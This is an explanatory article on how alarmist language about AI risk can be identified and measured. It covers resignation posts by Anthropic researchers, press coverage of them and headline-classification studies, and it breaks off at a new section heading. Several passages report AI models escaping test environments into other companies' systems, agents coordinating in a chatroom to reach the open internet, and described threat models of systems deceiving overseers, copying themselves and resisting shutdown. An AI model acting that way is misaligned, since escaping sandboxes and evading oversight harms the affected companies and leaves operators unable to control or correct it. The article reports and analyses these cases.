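# Alarmist Language in Public Communication about AI Risk

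## What makes a warning about AI alarmist

Public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) describe dangers ranging from fraud and lost jobs to human extinction. Since 2023, many of the gravest warnings have come from heads of AI companies, researchers at the leading laboratories, and some of the scientists whose work made today's systems possible. Critics often call these warnings alarmist, but they rarely say whether they mean that the words are too strong, that the speaker hasn't explained how the harm would happen, or that the danger isn't real.

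### The dangers, and who warns of them

Most AI risks fall under misuse, accidents and loss of control, or harm to work and society. Misuse means using a working system to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. Accidents cause damage that nobody intended. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which the operators can no longer stop the system. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a system that deceives its overseers, copies itself and resists being shut down. Much of the worry centres on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own more capable successors. The fear is that this will lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), said in September 2026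 that without more robust alignment he expects people to "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence.

Small accidents of this type have already happened. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Huamani reported in the Associated Press story *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives*.

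Harm to work and society includes lost jobs, higher electricity prices and misinformation. Harici cites research from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab that found entry-level employment had fallen by nearly 20% in the American sectors most exposed to AI. The people who raise these harms are often not the ones who talk about extinction. The University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* contrasts Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the Nobel-winning computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who fear catastrophe, with academics who think an apocalypse is a minor concern compared with the harm AI may be doing now. The Irish Times' *Forget Skynet, AI is more likely to terminate low-pay jobs* (2023) takes the second view in its title, and criticises warnings of "vague existential risks" for shifting responsibility to politicians. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction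 or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Three questions inside one word

Alarmist language, as used here, is wording that suggests more danger than the evidence or explanation offered with it supports. A reader can test a text against this definition without first settling whether AI will kill anyone. In everyday speech, an alarmist is someone who spreads exaggerated or needless fear, but that meaning is too loose for studying texts because applying it requires knowing how much fear is warranted.

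The reader compares the wording of a warning with the causal account, which states what would trigger the harm, what steps would lead to it, who would be harmed, how likely it is and when, and what the evidence is. Some texts contain an unspecified threat, meaning a danger from AI that is mentioned without any explanation of what it is or how it would arise.

The definition still calls for judgement, and people often dispute the label. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, uses "doomers" for those who worry about AI "past the point of rational fear", but the two sides disagree about where that point lies. Higgins also grants that recursive self-improvement is concerning on the face of it. Past false alarms don't settle the matter either. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looks for a common pattern behind the many predictions of technological doom that never came true, but allows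 that each prediction has "its own internal reasoning", which readers should evaluate apart from the trend.

It helps to ask separately how strong a warning's wording is, how fully it explains what would cause the harm, and whether its claim is true, because each can vary independently.

Strongly worded warnings differ in how much they explain. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter declaring that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a series of interconnected crises. The letter gives almost no account of how these would cause harm. Gizmodo remarked that Sharma did not name the further crises, and PC Gamer called the letter a "vaguepost". *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that argues against building superintelligence,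 uses even stronger wording. It states that if researchers build superintelligence with present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". But it also sets out its reasoning in steps that a reader can dispute individually: AI progress does not stop at the human level; a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals; those goals would very likely be the wrong ones; and a system that powerful with the wrong goals would be lethal.

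A writer can discuss human extinction, the same outcome MIRI describes, in calm language. The mathematician Timothy Gowers explained in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical AI safety because he does not know how worried he ought to be. He reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million, a thousandth of the world's population.

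Neither a warning's tone nor the detail of its explanation determines whether it is true. A neighbour who shouts "Get out!" may be right without explaining anything, and an engineer's report that traces a fire through every room can still be wrong about the wiring. Readers can inspect each step of MIRI's argument, which is a strength, but that doesn't prove its conclusion. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, doubts that agents built on today's language models can become superintelligent on their own. If that is right, today's systems will never reach the first step in MIRI's argument.

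### A grid for reading any warning

The definition of a causal account yields five things to look for:

1. **Trigger:** the event or condition that starts the harm.
2. **Steps to harm:** how the trigger leads to damage.
3. **Who suffers, and how badly.**
4. **Likelihood and date.**
5. **Evidence:** what the speaker offers in support.

A reader can mark each part as stated, partly stated or missing.

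In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned about swarms of AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. According to Trent's summary in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), a swarm like the one that hit Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to twelve months through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". The summary includes a trigger, a step, a cost, a date and a recent incident, but no probability, since "could" covers everything from one in a thousand to nearly certain. It also doesn't explain how a swarm would get from one company's servers to the whole internet. Trent regards Anthropic's talk of existential risk as marketing, but that doesn't change which parts the account includes.

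An empty cell is not always a fault, since a forty-word post can't hold a full causal account and its writer may have given one elsewhere. People also disagree about how much detail someone giving a warning should provide. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, has demanded that people who predict extinction name a mechanism. The grid only records which parts a given audience received.

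### Common devices

Extinction vocabulary is the most conspicuous of the wordings that recur in warnings about AI, as in "kill us all" or the title of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Such words describe only how severe the outcome would be. That does not make them exaggerations, since a person who expects extinction has no milder word that would be accurate. In an anniversary post with the same title as the book, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) list the events of the year since publication, including AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked other companies. Those incidents are good evidence for the early steps of the argument (systems escape, coordinate and break into computers), but the last step, from there to everyone's death, is still an inference. Critics of the AI companies use the same vocabulary. Newport, who doubts the superintelligence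 story, writes of a "weapon of mass destruction" and mentions billions of deaths in the headline.

Comparisons with war and nuclear weapons convey scale quickly. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that AI threatens humanity on a level akin to nuclear weapons, in The Irish Times' paraphrase. The best-known example is the sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit organisation, published in the same month, and which Bensinger and colleagues reproduce: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Everyone knows roughly how a bomb or a virus kills. The comparison gives AI their severity, and a reader may not notice that no mechanism has come along with it. Other comparisons commit the speaker to less. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, likened the world's lack of readiness for AI to its lack of readiness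 for pandemics like COVID-19, NDTV reported in May 2026. That is a claim about preparation, and a person could accept it while thinking AI much less deadly than a virus. (In the same lecture Clark spoke of "a non-zero chance of killing everyone on the planet", which pairs the gravest outcome with the least informative probability available.)

A percentage can make a warning sound more precise than it is. Insiders use the term p(doom) for a person's single-figure estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives estimates ranging from 99.99%, by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to about 20%, by Musk, and much lower still by Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, who thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These estimates don't all refer to the same event. Some people count only extinction as doom,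 while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Reporters like to list Amodei's 25% beside estimates of extinction, but he was giving the chance of things going "really, really badly". Even one person's estimate can vary. Hinton has said 10% to 20%, and at another time more than 50%. He told CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess".

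Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that people should stop putting probabilities on existential risk from AI. Stating a probability implies expertise that Gold says nobody has, because no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. This seems right about how a lay audience interprets such numbers. Axios notes that a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, whereas people outside it think of an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of crashing. It is less clear that leaving out the number would be better. "AI could kill everyone" implies no expertise, but the audience has to guess whether the speaker means one chance in ten or one in a million. The problem is giving a percentage without a defined event, a time period or any reasoning.

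A speaker can give a warning authority by pointing to who believes it. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising very capable AI, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) calls it reckless to dismiss such people, since they see models that the public has not seen. That access does make their fear some evidence of danger, but the evidence is indirect, and outsiders cannot check what lies behind it. The article itself concedes that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise".

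Deadlines add urgency to a warning, but they usually only make it seem testable. If someone predicts that AI *could* kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't, the prediction has not failed.

### The Coxon and Hubinger posts

Nearly all of these devices appeared together in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He had joined Anthropic only in July, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

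Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the probability of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

paddo reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million, and Sharma's about 1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) warns against using this attention to judge whether a warning is true. He cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem plausible because people keep encountering it. This can happen as readily with a true warning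 as with a false one.

The table shows both messages coded with the grid, alongside the 2023 sentence from the Center for AI Safety. The coding is illustrative, as it is a single reading that no second coder has checked.

| Part of the grid | Coxon's posts | Hubinger's reply | The 2023 statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Partly stated: a race to self-improving superintelligence | Partly stated: superintelligence that nobody knows how to align | Missing |
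| Steps to harm | Partly stated: the systems can hack anything and acquire power and resources | Missing | Missing |
| Who suffers, and how badly | Stated: everyone dies | Stated: everyone dies | Stated: human extinction |
| Likelihood and date | Partly stated: a date, no probability | Stated: above 10%, within ten years | Missing |
| Evidence | Partly stated: colleagues' private fears, recent progress, the Hugging Face attack | Mostly missing: his own judgement and the lack of a plan | Missing from the text, which has signatures instead |

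Coxon describes coming systems that will be able to break into anything, transform any field overnight and "acquire real power and resources", but he does not say how people would then die or why a system with such powers would cause their deaths. He calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" that has made it easier for American laboratories to agree on a slower pace. He treats it more as a reason for hope about coordination than as evidence that extinction is near.

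Coxon's posts explain in some detail why people would build a thing they fear, but hardly at all how it would kill. A reader who saw only "gambling with our lives" got neither explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, a report for The Next Web, found his argument "more specific than the summary suggests". As Stanciuc restates it, Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, not fake. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

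Many of those who called Coxon vague wanted proof of misconduct. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Forlini (2026) asked for emails, screenshots or an occasion when leaders ignored a warning sign. She quotes the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon had revealed nothing that was not already public. These demands are reasonable for a whistleblower, but they fit Coxon less well because his complaint is about the race itself, which the companies run in the open. Forlini did credit him for giving up his shares. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his equity would have vested, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that he was promoting his employer.

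Hubinger gave the probability that Coxon had left out. He also changed the date, which hardly anyone remarked on. Ten years from September 2026 is 2036, well past the end of the decade. Gaydio also reported that Hubinger thought "the risk from present models is low" and that he worried about superintelligence arising once AI builds smarter versions of itself. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how humans would be wiped out. paddo calls the figure "a belief, not a measurement", remarkable for a laboratory's alignment lead to say in public but still a personal estimate.

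### What television and the press did with them

Most outlets led with the number, but small differences in wording changed what it referred to. PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026) puts "could" inside the probability. Read literally, it gives the chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a weaker claim than the same chance that it does so. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* and Fox Business' story of the same title omit "could" and make the stronger claim. Hubinger probably meant the stronger claim, though his own phrasing allows both readings. Fox LA also ran a line saying that AI "could wipe out humanity in a decade", with no percentage. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* combined Hubinger's figure with Coxon's accusation of "gambling with our lives" in a single headline.

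Deadlines also became more specific. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", and Forlini's headline changed this to 2030. *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, gave the same year but said that it was an interpretation. The phrase "Code Red" was the blogger's and does not appear in the seven posts. Forlini's headline also attributes to Coxon the claim that AI could kill everyone. His sentence reported that the people building it believe this. He plainly shares the belief, so the change is minor, but it removes the attribution that a careful reader would want to question.

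Not all coverage made the warning more alarming. Huamani's wire story changed "the people building AI" to "some working on AI development" and "kill us all" to a threat to human life. PBS carried that text under a headline that mentioned only the dangers of AI development. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported the low present risk alongside the 10%. Harici's article made the most lurid comparison in the coverage, to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a war with machines. It also gave some of the best causal detail, telling readers more about the Hugging Face break-in than Coxon had, including how the models set up a chatroom among themselves and used it to reach the open internet.

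A few writers tried to fill in the missing steps. Axios' explainer, published the day after the resignation, described a rogue system that evades oversight, copies itself, and then helps to make biological weapons, cripples infrastructure or centralises power. The explainer included little detail about how each of these would happen, but it gave readers specific claims to question. Axios also reported the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control.

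Newport got much further in explaining the trigger. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that sends a language model a description of its goal and situation, carries out whatever the model suggests, updates its record of the situation and repeats the process. He says this becomes dangerous when developers give the agent hacking tools, remove the model's guardrails, put few checks on its actions and leave it running unsupervised for days. A regulator could write a rule against that. But Newport is guessing that this is what Hubinger had in mind. Hubinger was talking about superintelligence, which Newport doubts, and Newport's mechanism explains a smaller disaster.

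The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which lists the resignation under the title *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (OECD, 2026). Anyone who measures danger by counting entries in such a list would therefore be including a warning in the count. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, a media column in The Irish Times, judged that the coverage had left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

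### The one-sentence statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's sentence of 30 May 2023 fills less of the grid than anything Coxon or Hubinger wrote, because it states only the severity of the risk. The Journal, an Irish news site, called it a "short, vague pronouncement" at the time. It did have prominent signatories, including Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom Bensinger and colleagues describe as the three most cited living scientists in AI.

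The wording is nonetheless much calmer than "gambling with our lives". It sets no deadline, doesn't mention killing, and makes a claim about priorities. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign it sincerely, and so could someone who put it at 90%. A single sentence presumably appeals partly because people who disagree about the mechanism, the odds and the date can all sign it. But a reader can't tell what the signatories agree on beyond the sentence itself.

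Whether the scientists' one-sentence statement calling for AI risk to be a priority is alarmist depends on how much weight a reader gives its signatories. If the considered opinion of leading scientists is evidence, the call goes little further than that evidence supports. But the statement gives no reasons for a reader to assess. *The Problem*, by Bensinger and colleagues, quotes it near the start and then gives its own step-by-step argument, but signing the statement does not commit anyone to that argument.

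## How alarm in a text is measured

To measure alarm across thousands of articles, researchers use content analysis, which sorts texts into categories by fixed rules so that their features can be counted and compared. The researchers choose a sample, write down what each label means, and have people or software apply the labels. Most of the software measures tone. To measure explanation, researchers use other tools, such as semantic-frame analysis (coding who does what to whom) or the extraction of reasoning chains. They use story-moral extraction to identify the lesson a text teaches.

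### Choosing the texts

Most studies begin with a keyword search in a news database, so their results depend partly on which articles the database returns. Karanouh (2023), in *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges*, first collected headlines by hand from Google News. For dates more than two months back, the service listed at most 20 articles a day, compared with about 150 for recent days. A sample built that way would have shown coverage rising sharply even if newspapers had published the same number of stories every day. Karanouh instead took 10,902 headlines from Perigon, a commercial aggregator, but outsiders can't inspect how Perigon picks its top 100 sources.

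Keyword searches also miss articles that discuss AI in other words, and they catch articles that mention it only in passing. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) avoids these problems by collecting 22,230 articles from the AI sections of ten technology outlets, including Wired and The Verge. However, this method excludes general newspapers and any story about AI that an editor filed under politics.

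The sampling dates also affect the measurement, because news follows events. *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI*, a study of medical coverage, gives this as a reason its sample may not represent the whole year. A sample from the week after Coxon's resignation would probably contain far more alarmed language than one from a month earlier.

Many studies analyze only headlines, which are easy to collect. A headline of about eleven words is too short to explain what causes a danger, so these studies can measure how strong the wording is but not whether the article explained the danger.

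### Codebooks and human coders

A codebook tells coders which label to give and when. *Population health AI researchers’ perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* codes an article as negative if it notes harms or challenges and omits the contrasting view or mentions it only briefly. It codes an article as balanced if it details good and bad equally, or if the coder can't tell where the article stands. The rule is clear, but it measures balance rather than alarm. A sober report on one well-documented harm is coded as negative, while an article that gives equal space to predictions of paradise and extinction is coded as balanced.

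*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses a scale that comes closer to measuring strength of wording. It codes 63,926 Chinese headlines on five levels: objective description, objective description with a slant, emotional or numerical shock, suspense or threat, and several of these devices at once. Of the technology headlines, 15.5% fell in the top two levels. The scale still puts a teaser that withholds the ending on the same level as a threat, and it gives a threat the same code whether or not the threat is real.

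Two coders then label the same texts separately, and the researchers check how often they agree. Raw agreement can mislead. If nine headlines in ten are harmless, two coders who mark nearly everything harmless will agree most of the time without having read much. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts the coders agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

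Suppose two coders read the same 100 headlines and each marks 10 as fear-inducing. Both mark 4 of the same ones, each marks 6 that the other does not, and neither marks the remaining 84.

- Observed agreement: (4 + 84) / 100 = 0.88
- Chance agreement: (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82
- Kappa: (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

Agreement of 88% sounds excellent. But at least one coder flagged 16 headlines, and they agreed on only 4 of those.

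Fear is hard to code in practice. Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022), in *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, recruited Americans online to label headlines from popular US outlets. When the choice was positive or negative, pairs of people agreed 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.59. When they had to choose among anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral, agreement fell to 36% and kappa to 0.16. These last two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 24% agreement. If a study counts fearful headlines without reporting how well its coders agreed, their agreement could easily have been poor.

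The check can also be too small to show much. *Disaster Emotion*, a study of disaster news, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 (alpha is similar to kappa but also handles more than two coders). That is respectable, but it is based on only 50 passages and eleven emotions, fewer than five passages per emotion on average. Even good agreement shows only that coders apply a rule in the same way, which they can do when the rule is bad.

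### Word lists

The simplest software looks words up in a list. VADER, a tool designed for social media, has more than 7,500 entries, each rated from −4 to 4. Kelber's tutorial for JSTOR Labs lists "awful" at −2.0 and "awesome" at 3.1. VADER adjusts the ratings for things like intensifying words, adds them to get a sum s, and converts s to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15). A text whose only rated word is "awful" scores about −0.46.

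The method fails when a threat contains no threatening words. Karanouh found that VADER rated a headline saying that "A Lot Of People Are Going To Be Out Of A Job" neutral and "Meet ChatGPT, the artificial intelligence chat bot that could take your job" positive. The positive rating is probably due to the word "intelligence", which has a positive score in VADER's list, so spelling out the name of the technology raises a headline's score. Karanouh read the headlines about jobs and labelled nearly twice as many negative as VADER had. No second coder checked those labels, though it's hard to see how the chatbot headline could be good news for its reader.

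*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) tests VADER on passages that convey an emotion without naming it. VADER's median score had the wrong sign for six of eight emotions. It was slightly positive for passages conveying rage, grief and loathing, and negative for those conveying admiration. VADER could similarly fail to flag a calm, precise description of how an AI system might kill people.

The opposite mistake occurs when a word is usually grim but ordinary in its field. *On Quantifying Sentiments of Financial News* (2023) cites a finding by Loughran and McDonald that almost 75% of the negative words in a general-purpose Harvard list aren't negative in finance. The same problem occurs in news about AI. The headline "Artificial intelligence could help doctors predict breast cancer risks" is hopeful, but it contains the words "cancer" and "risks".

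### Trained classifiers and language models

A classifier learns from texts that people have labelled, then estimates the probability of each label for a new text. Because it weighs words in context, it can learn that "cancer" in a headline about early detection is not alarming. It is less accurate on texts unlike those it learned from. The classifier that Rozado and colleagues used for positive and negative tone had reached about 93% accuracy on a mixture of test sets, but on news headlines its accuracy was 75%. A second classifier, for the seven emotion labels, matched the human labels 39% of the time, a low rate but about the same as the rate at which people agreed with each other.

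Rozado and colleagues argue that such errors average out over many headlines. They simulated a classifier with the same error rates and found that averages over 100 headlines a year could not recover a known trend, while averages over 10,000 could for every emotion except surprise. This is a fair defence of their main result, a 150% rise in the share of fearful headlines between 2000 and 2019. It is weaker support for estimates of how many headlines are fearful in a given year, because a larger sample does not correct a classifier that raises too many false alarms.

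Long articles are also hard to score. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* used a classifier that was trained on tweets and can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so the researchers split articles into chunks and averaged the scores. An article with one paragraph on human extinction and nine on product launches would get a mild score.

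Researchers can now skip the training and describe the labels to a large language model in plain words. In *Trends in the psychedelic renaissance*, a study of news about psychedelic drugs, a model's sentiment scores closely tracked the average of 29 human raters' scores and were more consistent than the raters' own. But the wording of the request affects the answer. In *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025), GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classed more news articles as positive when it wasn't given definitions of the sentiment categories.

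Headline wording also affects a model's severity rating. Zhou and Zhang wrote several headlines for each of 60 events, half of them real, and asked four Chinese models to rate how severe each event was on a five-point scale. Emotional wording combined with an approximate number raised the rating by 0.65 to 0.88 points over a plain headline about the same event, while positive wording lowered it by 0.34 to 0.52 points. When the models also received the article, the distortion shrank by 54% to 80%.

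A model that reacts to wording is useful for measuring only how strong the wording is. To detect alarmist language, a model has to judge the danger separately from the wording, but the wording influences these models' judgement. In the same study, twenty human raters, like the models, found headlines with a negative verb more misleading than plain ones.

### Samuel's study of 67,091 headlines

*Fear of Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), a preprint from Jim Samuel's group at Rutgers University, uses nearly all of these methods on one collection of headlines. The team searched the Google News feed for "AI", "A.I." and "Artificial Intelligence" between November 2020 and February 2024. After removing duplicates and translating foreign headlines into English, they had 67,091 headlines, more than half from 2023. The largest source was AI Times, a South Korean site, followed by Forbes and PR Newswire,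 which distributes press releases. The collection also includes company blogs from Microsoft and Nvidia. The sample is probably more positive than one drawn only from newspapers, because companies seldom issue press releases that raise alarm about their own products.

People then labelled a random 12,000 of the headlines and judged that 1,284 of them, or 10.7%, induced fear. The doubt about this figure comes from the labelling, because random selection adds a margin of error of only about half a percentage point either way.

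The team classed a headline as fear if it "evoked fear, worry, anxiety, or concern". Concern is a low bar, and coders had to guess at a reader's reaction instead of pointing to something in the text. The team put "OpenAI aiming to create AI as smart as humans" in the fear class, reasoning that it raises social, ethical and moral concerns, although the headline reports a company's stated goal and doesn't mention danger. "AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses, warns expert" was also classed as fear, although the expert is arguing against the doomsday warnings. Elsewhere, the team counted "ai ethics", "ai safety" and "responsible ai" among the phrases used in headlines to promote fear.

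The team acknowledges that some headlines were hard to label and says the labels went through several rounds of review, but it gives no figure for agreement between coders. This is a serious omission because Rozado and colleagues found low agreement on emotion labels (a kappa of 0.16), although a yes-or-no question about fear should be easier than a choice among seven labels.

The sentiment tools gave conflicting results. FLAIR, a trained classifier, labelled 60% of all the headlines positive and 40% negative. The team takes the 40% as a possible sign of "fear and apprehension", but FLAIR as they used it has no neutral label. It has to label a headline positive or negative even when the team considers it neutral, as with "Stanford Releases Report on the Current State of AI". Negative headlines are also not necessarily fearful, and one of the team's own examples is "Stupid Artificial Intelligence".

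Three word-list tools gave average headline scores with different signs. VADER's average was 0.175 and TextBlob's was −0.040, both on scales from −1 to 1. AFINN's was 0.346, on a different scale, because AFINN adds up word scores of −5 to 5. TextBlob's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.29, so its slightly negative average indicates little about a typical headline.

The team also used Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to group the headlines by topic. It found 189 topics, which the team sorted into five categories, including "AI's Impending Dangers" and "Positive Capabilities of AI". The team doesn't report how many headlines were in each category, so the grouping can show that stories about danger exist but not how common they are.

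The team concludes that AI headlines contain an "unreasonable level of emotional negativity", but nothing in the data supports the word "unreasonable". To say that there is too much fear, one needs to know how much would be right, and the study has no technical assessment of AI's dangers to compare the headlines with. It also doesn't compare them with headlines on other subjects, although fear was rising in American news generally long before ChatGPT. The team partly concedes this by leaving it to future research to separate justified concerns from hyped ones. If every alarmist headline evokes at least some concern, then at most 10.7% of the headlines in this sample could be alarmist, based on these labellers' judgments.

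The preprint relies on two premises where it should have used a benchmark. One is that "AI is no more dangerous than a math or statistics textbook", because harm depends on what people do with it. This is a reasonable position on misuse, since a manual on pathogens also does harm only if someone acts on it, although a tool that helps an unskilled person through each step adds more danger than a book does. The premise doesn't fit accidents or loss of control at all, because AI systems can do things that a textbook can't. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers. The team was writing in 2024, before that happened, but people were already arguing about whether AI systems might come to act against their operators' wishes. The team assumed that they can't, and so counted every headline about dangerous AI as a misrepresentation before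 anyone had labelled it.

The other premise, based on an analogy with a pinch of cyanide in a large bowl of rice, is that a small amount of frightening news can do great damage. If that is true, as it may be, then 1% of headlines being frightening would be alarming, as would 10.7%, so counting them was hardly necessary.

*The Rise of Artificial Intelligence Phobia!* (Samuel, Khanna and colleagues, 2025), a later, peer-reviewed version published in IEEE Access, reports a "persistent presence" of fear-laden language. Its abstract no longer contains the word "unreasonable", but it still opens by calling public fear disproportionate to "AI's actual potential". The version of the abstract in a notice on Rutgers' website, *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025), has "factually documented capabilities and implications" instead. These are different standards, since a technology's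 potential may go well beyond what anyone has documented. The methods listed in the abstracts all analyse headlines, and none of them measures what AI can do.

### Why most flagged headlines may be false alarms

Samuel's group also tested whether software could find the fearful headlines, which might one day let an online tool flag them for readers. The test set combined the 1,284 fear headlines with an equal number of others, so half were fearful, compared with roughly one in nine in the news. The results therefore don't directly show how well the software would work on ordinary news.

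DistilBERT, a small classifier that someone else had trained to detect fear-mongering, did the worst. Its precision for fear was 0.69, meaning that 69% of the headlines it flagged also had a human label of fear. It caught 58.1% of the fear headlines (its recall) and wrongly flagged 25.9% of the rest, including "Artificial Intelligence Begins to Enter the World of Stock Investment".

Now give the same classifier 1,000 headlines in their natural proportions:

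- 107 are fearful by the human labels, and it flags 58.1% of them, about 62.
- 893 are not, and it flags 25.9% of them, about 231.
- It flags 293 in all, of which 62 are right: 62 / 293 ≈ 21%.

Only about one flagged headline in five would match the human label. The classifier hasn't got any worse. There are simply many more harmless headlines for it to be wrong about. In general, if π is the true share of fear headlines, r the recall and f the rate of false alarms among the others,

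precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

This gives DistilBERT's 0.69 when π is 0.5, and 0.21 when π is 0.107. The calculation assumes that the harmless headlines in the test set resemble harmless headlines in general.

The other classifiers do better, some of them much better:

| Classifier | Fear headlines caught | Others wrongly flagged | Precision, half-and-half set | Precision at 10.7% | Share of all headlines flagged |
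|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 58% | 26% | 69% | 21% | 29% |
| Logistic regression | 84% | 18% | 82% | 36% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | 71% | 6% | 93% | 60% | 13% |
| Mistral | 64% | 2% | 97% | 79% | 9% |

The first three columns of figures come from the preprint's results, and the last two are calculated from the formula. Logistic regression is a simple statistical model, which the team trained on part of its labelled headlines. Llama 2 and Mistral are general language models from 2023. The team gave them a description of the task and some examples. Today's models would probably do better still. The table leaves out XGBoost, the method with the highest reported accuracy, because the preprint's figures for it conflict. The counts printed under its name give an accuracy of 81.2%, not the reported 83.3%, and they fit the results listed for another method, Random Forest.

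The usual scores can be misleading. Logistic regression has the highest accuracy in the table, 83%, and detects the largest share of fearful headlines, but nearly two in three of its flags would be wrong in everyday use. Mistral is slightly less accurate, at 81%, but only about one in five of its flags would be wrong, because it rarely flags harmless headlines.

The last column matters most for studies of the news. A researcher who ran DistilBERT over a year of coverage would report that 29% of AI headlines spread fear, while one who ran Mistral over the same headlines would report 9%. If the error rates are known, the researcher can correct most of the error by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share and dividing the result by the difference between recall and the false-alarm rate. For DistilBERT, that is (0.2935 − 0.259) / (0.581 − 0.259), which lowers the estimate from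 29% to 10.7%. The corrected estimate still depends on the judgment of the people who labelled the headlines, and they classed OpenAI's plan to build AI "as smart as humans" as fear.

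## How news of earlier hazards compared with technical assessments

Unlike Samuel's team, researchers who study news of older hazards can usually compare it with benchmarks such as death statistics, published experiments or official exposure limits. They found that newsrooms choose which dangers to cover with little regard for how many people die of them. They also found that the stories exaggerated less than many scientists expected but left out a great deal of information, especially about how likely the harm was.

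### Coverage and deaths

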